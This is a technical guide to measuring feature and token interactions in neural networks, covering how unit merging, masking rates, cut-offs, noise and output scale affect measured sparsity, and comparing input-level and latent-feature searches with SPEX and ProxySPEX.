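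Even a table of random numbers appears to become simpler when units merge. On average, its non-empty Fourier coefficients have equal shares of the variance. With ten units, 968 of the 1,023 non-empty sets have more than two members, so the residual above order two is about 0.95. If the analyst merges the units into five pairs, 32 of the 1,024 scores remain, and they are still random. Only 16 of the 31 non-empty sets now have more than two members, so the residual falls to about 0.52, as it would with random groupings.

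Merging tokens into a phrase also changes how often the model receives the phrase intact. In the earlier idiom example, when the four tokens were separate units, one mask in 16 kept the idiom whole and the residual above order one was 0.73. When the idiom was a single unit, half of the masks kept it whole and the residual was zero.

The analyst can separate these causes by masking tokens more lightly. If each token stays with probability 0.84, the whole idiom survives in half of the masks, as it does when it is one unit. For a phrase of L tokens, the matching probability is 2^(−1/L). With this lighter masking, the token residual is 0.24, so about two thirds of the apparent fall came from how rarely the complete idiom appeared in the masked inputs. The rest comes from masks that break the idiom, which never occur when the analyst masks whole phrases.

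Ma and colleagues give a general formula for the effect of the masking rate. If each unit stays with probability p, a set of k units contributes

[p(1 − p)]ᵏ × (average interaction of the set)²

to the variance, where the average is over random masks of the other units. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 1/2 and about 0.19 at p = 3/4, so lighter masking shrinks the high orders most. However, the average interaction also depends on p, because the other units are then present more often. This second effect can outweigh the first.

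### When the masking rate decides the verdict

Suppose a prompt contains two sentences that both state the same two facts, a name and a date. The model scores 1 if it can read each fact at least once and 0 otherwise. The finest units are the four mentions. The analyst can merge them by sentence, in which case either unit is enough (an OR), or by fact, in which case the model needs both units (an AND). The residuals above order one are:

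| Chance that each unit stays | Four mentions | Two sentences | Two facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| 1/2 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3/4 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.14 |

With heavy masking, merging by sentence makes the function look nearly additive, while merging by fact makes it look less additive than before merging. With light masking, merging by fact makes the function look much more additive, and merging by sentence barely changes it. The two groupings do equally well at a masking rate of 1/2.

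This happens because an OR departs from additivity when both units are present, since the second adds nothing, and heavy masking seldom leaves both. An AND of two units behaves additively near the complete input, where removing either unit changes the output by the same amount. The exception is the rare mask that removes both. All six results for merged units are correct, but they describe different sets of inputs. The light-masking result is more relevant to a claim about the prompt as written, because its inputs are closer to the original.

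Some published findings are less fragile than this example. When Ma and colleagues raised the probability of keeping each latent feature from 0.5 to 0.75, adding pairs still improved the ranking of feature subsets in all nine combinations they checked. This supports their conclusion about ranking but does not show that the residuals stayed the same.

### Cut-offs that move when units merge

A count of salient interactions can fall because the cut-off rose. Suppose each word in a ten-word phrase adds 1 to the score, and ten separate pairs of words elsewhere have interactions of 0.3. With single words as units, Ren and colleagues' cut-off of 5% of the strongest interaction is 0.05, so all ten words and all ten pairs are salient. After the analyst merges the phrase into one unit, its effect is 10 and the cut-off rises to 0.5. The pairs still have interactions of 0.3, but they are now below the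 cut-off, so only the phrase's first-order effect is salient.

*Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different cut-off, 2% of the average change in score between fully masked and complete inputs. Merging changes neither input, so this cut-off stays the same. In the example it is 2% of 13, or 0.26, and ten of the 11 interactions that are salient after merging are pairs. An analyst would therefore call the merged description mostly pairwise under this cut-off but additive under the other.

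The residual has a similar weakness. In this example it falls from 0.021 to 0.002 because masking the whole phrase changes the score by 10, which increases the total variance. The variance from the pairs is 0.056 both times, so the protocol reports the variance itself.

Ren and colleagues defend their cut-off by arguing that the scores in an interaction should either cancel exactly or leave a considerable remainder, so a well-trained network is very unlikely to produce a tiny nonzero interaction by coincidence. This fits a network that applies a few logical rules, but a network whose output follows a smooth curve can easily produce small interactions at many orders. Plotting the number of interactions counted at each cut-off would show how much the choice matters.

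### Noise

If each score has independent noise of variance σ², the interaction among the units in a set S has noise of variance 2^|S| × σ². The standard deviation of that noise grows from 1.4σ for one unit to 4σ for four and 32σ for ten.

This makes fine units look less sparse. Suppose the noise in each score is 1% of the strongest interaction and the cut-off is 5%. With ten units, noise alone would push about 380 of the 1,023 non-empty sets over the cut-off, compared with about two of 31 with five merged units. An analyst could mistake this drop for a large simplification, even if the model does not combine any units.

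Ren and colleagues remove noise before they count interactions. They allow each score to be adjusted by up to 4% of the total change between the fully masked and the complete input, and choose the adjustments that minimise the total strength of the interactions. This is sensible if such small irregularities are noise. But an interaction of five words combines 32 scores, so the adjustments could in principle shift it by up to 128% of the total change. Some of the sparsity may therefore come from the adjustments.

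Noise affects Fourier coefficients and residuals less, but it still adds the same variance at both levels. That variance is a larger share of the total where the total is smaller, which is often with the finer units. If the output is random, as when the model samples text, running each mask twice gives an estimate of the noise to subtract.

### Logits and probabilities

Hoyt and Owen (2020), in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, show how much the output scale affects measured interaction order. They studied a network that classifies handwritten digits from 784 pixels. They replaced pixels with random values from 13 distributions instead of masking them, and calculated the mean dimension (the average interaction order) before and after softmax, the final step that turns raw scores into probabilities.

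Before softmax, the mean dimension was between 1.35 and 1.92 for every digit and distribution. After softmax, it was mostly between about 3 and 20. Hoyt and Owen explain that softmax exponentiates the scores, which turns sums into products, and products can have high-order interactions.

The scale can also reverse a comparison. The table shows the mean dimension for the digit 0 output with pixel values from two sources:

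| Source of pixel values | Raw score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Images of zeros | 1.92 | 3.52 |
| Images of ones | 1.48 | 36.12 |

On pixels from images of ones, the network has slightly lower order when measured on the raw score, but ten times as high an order when measured on the probability. Two of the order estimates for the digit 1 output after softmax were 936 and 4,109, which is impossible with only 784 pixels. The probability hardly varied in those cases, so dividing by its tiny variance magnified the estimation error. Residuals are unreliable for the same reason when masking barely changes the output.

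The output scale can affect coarse units more than fine ones. Removing a whole phrase usually changes the output more than removing one token, so it is more likely to push a probability close to 0 or 1, as in Delaunay's tests with three code words. A logit or log-odds score avoids this limit. If a fall in order appears only with probabilities, the analyst should attribute it to the scale unless other evidence suggests a different cause.

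### What studies of ten chosen units show

Many published counts of sparse interactions come from one research group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which usually analyses about ten units so that it can run every mask. Two of its studies report these averages:

| | Ren and colleagues | *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Ten content words | Ten words or phrases, ten blocks of an early feature map, or nine parts of a 3D shape |
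| Interactions counted | AND | AND and OR |
| Cut-off | 5% of the strongest interaction | 2% of the average change in score |
| Average number salient | 29 to 51 of 1,024 | 10.2 to 79.1 of 2,048 (1,024 for 3D shapes) |

The counts are far below the hundreds that random scores would give, so they reflect structure in the models. But the two columns are not comparable, because they cover different kinds of interaction and use different cut-offs.

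The researchers also selected which cases to include in the tables. Ren and colleagues gave language models at least 30 words from a paragraph and had them predict the next word. They discarded cases where the model predicted a word such as "the" or "a", or where revealing the ten chosen words raised the score too little.

The averages of 29 to 51 cover only the 85% to 90% of cases where the mean score rose steadily as more words became visible, which the proof requires. In the remaining cases, the averages were 43 to 80. The count also varied widely between sentences. For OPT-1.3B, the standard deviation was 52 and the mean was 29.

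The most important choice is that all other words stay in place. If B is the set of words that the analyst never masks, a lemma by Ren and colleagues gives the measured interaction of a set T of chosen words:

J(T) = Σ I(T ∪ B′), summed over all subsets B′ of B.

The measured interaction therefore includes every interaction between the chosen words and the fixed ones, but its order counts only the chosen words. In "raining cats and dogs", "and" is not a content word, so it would stay visible and the fourth-order interaction would appear as third-order. If "raining" were the only chosen word from the idiom, the interaction would appear as a first-order effect. As with merging, fixing words cannot raise the highest order or the number of nonzero interactions.

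The input texts are also never heavily masked, since at most ten of 30 or more words are missing, and on average only five. These results support the claim that ten selected words have few interactions while the rest of the text is intact, but they do not show that all the words of the text together have only a few dozen interactions.

Ma and colleagues' steering experiment shows how much the number of selected units can matter. The residual above order one was 0.26 with six steering directions and 0.79 with 20 that included those six, although it did not rise at every step.

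The fit in *Mathematical Principles* also favours sparsity, because it minimises the total strength of the AND and OR interactions and only has to match each score to within 2% of the average change. The 100 strongest interactions explain 99.7% of the variance, but the researchers calculated this on the same masks they used for fitting. This result shows that the table of scores compresses well, but it does not test whether the interactions predict scores for new masks.

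A short list of interactions need not be unique, either. In *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran a similar sparse fit twice on the same BERT model and sentence, with different starting values. The two lists of the 100 strongest interactions overlapped by only 21%. An analyst who compares units using such lists could mistake a different solution for an effect of merging. The residual avoids this problem because the best model of a given order makes the same predictions however the analyst divides them between AND and OR.

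For images, *Mathematical Principles* could have made the count without leaving any block permanently visible. In a separate test of how the average score changes with masking, it merged the 25 feature-map blocks into 13 units that covered the whole grid and ran all 8,192 masks. The same scores would give exact residuals above orders one and two, and other ways of pairing neighbouring blocks could serve as the control.

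## Deciding whether to search the inputs or the internal representations

Searching the inputs means masking parts of a text or image to find which parts jointly affect the output, while searching latent features means masking parts of an activation to find which features the later layers combine. The two searches can find different interaction orders in the same model on the same prompt, and both results can be correct, because the network may combine words before the layer where the analyst starts masking.

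### "Never fails" in two stages

Suppose a network's early layers turn words into latent features, and its later layers turn the features into a logit. Feature N has strength 1 if the review contains "never", feature F if it contains "fails", and feature P only if it contains both. Each version of the later layers described below gives the same four scores as the two-word table at the start: 1 with neither word, −1 with only "never", −3 with only "fails" and 3 with both.

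| What the later layers compute | Interaction between N and F | Residual above order one, features as units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − 2N − 4F + 8P | 0 | 0 |
| 1 − 2N − 4F + 5P + 3NF | 3 | 0.07 |
| 1 − 2N − 4F + 8NF | 8 | 0.80 |

With words as units, all three networks have an interaction of 8 and a residual of 0.8, so masking words and recording the logit cannot distinguish them. In the top row, the early layers do all the combining, so masking features shows three separate effects and no interaction. In the bottom row, the later layers do all the combining, and the features interact exactly as the words do. In the middle row, the later layers produce 3 of the 8, but the residual among features is only 0.07 because P's own effect accounts for most of the variance.

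A feature search also starts from the activation for the complete sentence, so it cannot test features that are inactive there. For example, if the early layers replace N and F with a single praise feature whenever both words are present, the feature table omits the score of −3 for "fails" alone.

To find out where the words combine, the analyst can mask words and record the strength of each feature as well as the logit. P has strength 1 when both words are kept and 0 on the other three masks, so it contains a second-order word interaction of 1. If the later layers simply add up the features' effects, then for any non-empty set of words T

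I(T) = Σ wⱼ · Iⱼ(T), summed over all features j,

where wⱼ is the effect of feature j on the logit per unit of strength, and Iⱼ(T) is the interaction among the words in T when the output number is the strength of feature j. In the top row this gives −2 × 0 − 4 × 0 + 8 × 1 = 8, the whole word interaction. In the middle row it gives 5, and the missing 3 arises in the later layers. Every masked run already computes all the feature strengths on the way to the logit, so recording them requires no further runs.

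### Evidence that early layers join tokens

The evidence for such a first stage is good for the pieces of a word and weaker for phrases. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split single-token words such as "cats" into pieces ("ca" and "ts") and gave them to Llama 2 7B. They compared the activation at the last piece with the model's input token vectors. For 93% of the words, the original word was the closest match in at least one layer.

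Words split into several tokens need a different test. Kaplan and colleagues took the activation at a word's last token, inserted it into a prompt for repeating a word, and checked whether the model produced the original word. It did in 64% of cases with activations from layers 5 to 7. About 23% of the words could not be recovered from any layer, so some words may never become single units, at least not at their last token.

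These tests show that one position holds the whole word, but not how it got there. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) traced how the word is assembled by copying activations between runs. The study paired artificially split words such as "poor" (po + or) and "error" (err + or), choosing pairs where Llama 2 7B rebuilt one word well and the other badly. It then copied the attention output at the last piece from the "poor" run into the "error" run. Copying it in only the second of the model's 32 layers moved the final representation 53% of the way to "poor".

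When the two words shared their first piece instead, copying the attention output had almost no effect, while copying the output of the same layer's MLP closed 53% of the gap. Attention therefore brings in information about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the last piece. Busigin and Pinter found the same pattern in 12 models, mostly within the first 6% to 30% of the layers. If an analyst masks latent features in a middle layer, the model has probably already joined most subwords.

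"Never fails" is two whole words, so this result may not apply to it. Busigin and Pinter repeated the attention test with ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", and it closed only 6.2% of the gap, versus 50.8% for split words on a comparable measure. But "the cat" means little more than its parts, so the test does not show how models handle phrases whose words change each other's meaning.

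Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, offer some evidence about longer units. They trained linear classifiers to predict nearby tokens from the activations of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. At the last token of multi-token words and of names such as "Star Wars", the classifiers' accuracy on both the current and the preceding tokens fell quickly in the early layers, but there was no such drop at other tokens. They suggest that the model overwrites the tokens with a representation of the whole word or name.

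They also used this drop to divide text into units automatically. For Llama 3, these units included phrases such as "thank you for your understanding". However, the method recovered fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the text, and only about 5% of the sequences it found in Llama 3 were multi-token words or names. The analyst therefore cannot assume that a phrase has its own feature and has to test each phrase by masking its words.

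### How SPEX and ProxySPEX search

SPEX and ProxySPEX work with any units the analyst can mask, whether in the input or inside the network. They differ in how they choose the masks and in what they assume about the interactions.

SPEX relies on the Fourier merging rule. SPEX links each unit to a random subset of eight switches and keeps the unit when an odd number of its switches are on. The eight switches have 256 settings, and running the model on all of them groups the Fourier coefficients into 256 sums. Since few coefficients are large, many sums contain only one large coefficient.

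To identify the set of units behind a large sum, SPEX repeats the 256 runs with some units flipped between kept and masked. Flipping one unit changes the sign of a coefficient only if the coefficient's set includes that unit. Suppose a sum contains only the coefficient for "never" and "fails", which is 2. Flipping "never" changes the sum to −2, flipping "acting" leaves it at 2, and flipping "never" and "fails" together also leaves it at 2.

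Flipping every unit separately would reveal the set, but a text of 1,000 words would need 1,000 repeats. Kang and colleagues instead choose the flips with an error-correcting code, the kind used to repair garbled messages. With their settings, 55 patterns of flips are enough for 1,000 words if the set has at most five members and the noise is low. After SPEX identifies a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from the other sums that contain it. This can leave another large coefficient alone in its sum, so SPEX repeats the process until it finds no more.

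ProxySPEX starts with ordinary random masks. It fits gradient-boosted trees to the scores, adding up many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones. A tree that splits on "never" and then on "fails" can represent their interaction. ProxySPEX then calculates the exact Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees and keeps the largest. Butler and colleagues found that about 200 coefficients were enough for film reviews and captioned images.

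A tree chooses its splits one at a time, so it has trouble finding a group of units whose smaller subsets have no effect. ProxySPEX therefore assumes that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if a set has a large coefficient, its subsets usually do too. Butler and colleagues tested this on film reviews and captioned images. For each of the largest coefficients, they removed one unit from its set and checked whether the smaller set's coefficient was also among the largest. On average, this was true more than 80% of the time.

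The assumption holds for an AND, whose Fourier coefficients are equal, but fails for a parity pattern, which has only one nonzero coefficient. The trees performed poorly in simulations with ten random sets of five units and no smaller effects. SPEX is the better choice for an analyst who suspects a rule of this kind.

### What each search costs

Kang and colleagues use three random sets of switches for each input, so their standard setting takes about 3 × 256 × (number of flip patterns + 1) runs. This gives 3 × 256 × 36 = 27,648 runs for 37 to 92 units and 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 for 974 to 1,992 units. Butler and colleagues gave ProxySPEX at most 8n log₂ n runs for n units.

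| Units | Method | Model runs per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 12 phrases | Every mask | 4,096 |
| 64 sentences | ProxySPEX | up to 3,072 |
| 64 sentences | SPEX | 27,648 |
| 512 words | ProxySPEX | up to 36,864 |
| 512 words | SPEX | 39,168 |
| 16 latent features at one layer | Fits up to order two | 384 |

At these budgets, ProxySPEX uses a ninth as many runs as SPEX for 64 sentences, but only 6% fewer for 512 words, and it uses more than SPEX above about 540 units. ProxySPEX's budget here is the largest that Butler and colleagues tried, so fewer runs may be enough. On film reviews and captioned images, it matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the runs. It was only three to five times faster, because fitting the trees also takes time.

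More runs may still not produce a good description of a long text. On reviews of more than 1,000 words, SPEX explained 71% of the variance at its standard setting, while an additive model explained 59%.

The 384 runs for latent features come from Ma and colleagues' experiments. Each of these runs is also shorter, because the computation restarts at the layer where the analyst edits the activation. But searching latent features requires access to the activations and a trained dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders, dictionaries whose features approximate the outputs of a model's MLP layers, with up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They warn that this can take significant resources and effort up front, though the analyst can reuse the transcoders on many prompts.

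The analyst can download a dictionary for some open models. *circuit-tracer*, a free package on PyPI, uses ready-made transcoders to calculate the direct effect of each token and active feature on later features and on the output. This kind of tracing needs little computation. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) evaluates its circuits for a given input with one forward and one backward pass through the model.

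Tracing a feature back to the input does not measure interactions among words. In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, a feature adds up contributions from tokens and earlier features, and becomes active only if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose "never" and "fails" each contribute 1 to feature P, which has a threshold of 1.5. The graph contains two separate links of strength 1. But P's activation is 2 with both words and 0 with either one alone, so the words have an interaction of 2 and no first-order effects. To find the interaction, the analyst still has to mask the words, or at least account for the threshold.

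### Interactions among attention heads

An internal search can use units other than learned features. For example, Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to attention heads, the parallel parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Heads are part of the model's architecture, so no one has to train a dictionary first.

One study removed random subsets of attention heads from Llama 3.1 8B and measured the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. It did this separately for three groups of layers (1 to 3, 14 to 16 and 30 to 32), each with 96 heads. It tested 5,000 subsets per group, which took about two and a half hours on one H100 processor.

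They then used the fitted interactions to decide which heads to keep, and tested the reduced models on the other 111 questions. In all three groups and for every number of heads they tried, ProxySPEX chose better subsets than an additive model did, and did better than picking the most accurate of 5,000 random subsets. Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, add that removing heads this way can make the model more accurate on the task. With 111 questions, though, each answer changes the accuracy by almost one percentage point.

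In the fitted models, most heads in the early layers contribute separately. Interactions account for more of the variance in the deeper layers. These are mainly between heads in the same layer, even though each group of layers has fewer possible pairs within a layer (1,488) than across layers (3,072).

The way Butler and colleagues removed heads may explain some of the interaction they measured. After setting some heads in a layer to zero, they scaled up the others to compensate, multiplying them by two when 16 of 32 heads remained and by four when eight remained. Each head's contribution therefore depends on how many others in its layer remain, which is already an interaction. They used the same rule at every depth, so the rescaling alone does not explain why interactions increase in deeper layers. Repeating the experiment without rescaling would show how much it matters.

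The trend for heads also differs from that for latent features, which mostly became more additive in later layers. The two analyses used different units and measured different outputs, a logit difference for the features and accuracy for the heads.

The choice of output can affect the measured interaction even in an early layer. In their study of split words, Busigin and Pinter copied the outputs of individual heads in the second layer of Llama 2 7B. One head closed 17% of the gap and two others together closed 7%, but all three closed 39%, more than the 24% expected if their effects added. Heads that interact to assemble a word may still appear independent when the output is accuracy on history questions.

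### Are interactions or features more fundamental?

In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Quanshi Zhang, Qihan Ren and Siyu Lou suggest that interactions among inputs may be more fundamental than neurons because interactions, unlike individual neurons, transfer between inputs and between models.

A test of transfer between inputs used 50 photographs of people wearing glasses and 100 point clouds of motorbikes, each divided into nine labelled parts. The 100 most frequent salient interactions in each category covered 83.0% of the salient interactions in a typical face and 68.7% of the salient interactions in a typical motorbike.

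The same interactions clearly recur, since a random list of 100 would cover only about 10%. But high coverage could simply mean that most salient interactions have low order. Nine parts form only 45 sets with one or two members, or 90 if AND and OR interactions count separately, so a list of 100 has room for all of them. The parts also correspond by design, because annotators marked the same nine in every face.

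Zhang, Ren and Lou studied transfer between models by comparing two pairs of language models, and found that first- and second-order interactions were the most likely to be shared. They used only prompts where both models in a pair predicted the same next word, which makes shared interactions more likely.

Another test used two image classifiers trained on separate halves of a dataset. The classifiers shared more than 70% of interaction strength at order one, but only about 33% at order six. Interactions therefore transfer mainly when they are low-order, and which ones are low-order depends on the units.

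A more basic problem with using transfer between models to learn about their internal workings is that interactions depend only on a model's outputs. If two models give the same output for every masked input, they have identical interactions, even if one combines "never" and "fails" in its early layers and the other in its late layers. Shared interactions are therefore good evidence that two models behave alike but weak evidence that they compute their answers in the same way. Zhang, Ren and Lou themselves describe interactions as one possible representation, not fully equivalent to the function the network computes.

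Researchers who study circuits, the chains of internal steps behind a behaviour, start from latent features. Ameisen and colleagues call features "interpretable building blocks that the model uses in its computations". They reject single neurons as units because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda note that an interpretable feature is typically a mixture of very many neurons, so a circuit made of neurons becomes too large to follow.

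Both sides therefore agree that neurons make poor units. Zhang, Ren and Lou compare interactions with neurons, and in their main text they measure transfer only for interactions, so we cannot tell from their results whether interactions are more fundamental than latent features.

The best evidence for features comes from editing them. Because Ameisen and colleagues froze the attention patterns, their graphs could not explain why one token read from another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap by writing the attention score, from which the model calculates these patterns, as a sum over pairs of features:

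score = Σ qᵢᵀWkⱼ, summed over all pairs i, j.

Here qᵢ is feature i's contribution at the attending token, kⱼ is feature j's contribution at the token it might attend to, and W is a fixed matrix for each head. The score is a case of the quadratic rule in which features interact only across the two positions. It has no interactions above order two, apart from the effects of any normalisation. The attention pattern can have them, because the tokens share a limited total of attention and each token's weight therefore depends on the other tokens' scores.

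In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The original graph contained a direct link from "Sally" to the answer, which does not explain why the model chose that token. Kamath and colleagues found that features for the name of an aunt or uncle raised the attention score. When they removed these features from "Sally" only when calculating the scores in the relevant heads, the model guessed common aunt names instead.

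In a multiple-choice question, researchers weakened a "correct answer" feature on the right option and added it to a wrong one, to test whether the model would choose the wrong option instead. Experiments like these test a proposed mechanism directly, which measurements of transfer cannot do. But they provide evidence only for the edited features, and another dictionary might divide the same activation differently.

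A dictionary can also misplace the step where features combine. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies a small artificial model with a known circuit. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same outputs, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. If a network first built a feature for "never fails" and then used it to detect praise, such a dictionary could link the words directly to praise. The analyst would then misidentify the layer where the words combine.

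Whether to search inputs or learned features depends on the purpose of the analysis. Input interactions describe the model's behaviour without assumptions about its internal workings, but the analyst still has to choose the input units. Learned features can explain how the model produces that behaviour if the feature dictionary is good and edits confirm the proposed steps.

### A procedure for choosing

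1. **Check access.** Without access to the activations, the analyst can search only the inputs. This can still be very informative. The interaction among four words in the trolley puzzle came from GPT-4o mini's outputs alone. When Butler and colleagues replaced those four words with synonyms, the model's errors almost disappeared, whereas replacing only "trolley" made little difference.
2. **Choose units that fit the purpose.** To explain one answer or improve a prompt, search the words or sentences. To steer a model, search the features that will be added, at the layers and strengths that will be used. To remove heads, search the heads.
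3. **For comparisons between models, start with the inputs.** Use words or sentences, since subwords and dictionaries differ between models. If the models turn out to have the same interactions, only an internal search can show whether they also work in the same way.
4. **To find where words combine, record both stages.** Mask the words, and save the logit and the feature strengths from each run. Then calculate how much of the word interaction the features already contain.
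5. **Fit the input search to the budget.** With up to 12 units, run every mask. With more, use ProxySPEX first, and check its predictions on new masks. If they are poor, the interactions may not be hierarchical, and SPEX is worth its extra runs. If neither is affordable, merge words into sentences and then split the most influential ones, along with a few chosen at random.
6. **Count the prompts before training a dictionary.** For 1,000 prompts of 64 sentences, ProxySPEX at its largest budget needs about 3.1 million runs, compared with 384,000 shorter runs for 16 latent features per prompt. If a suitable dictionary already exists, the feature search is much cheaper. For a single prompt, training a new dictionary is rarely worthwhile.
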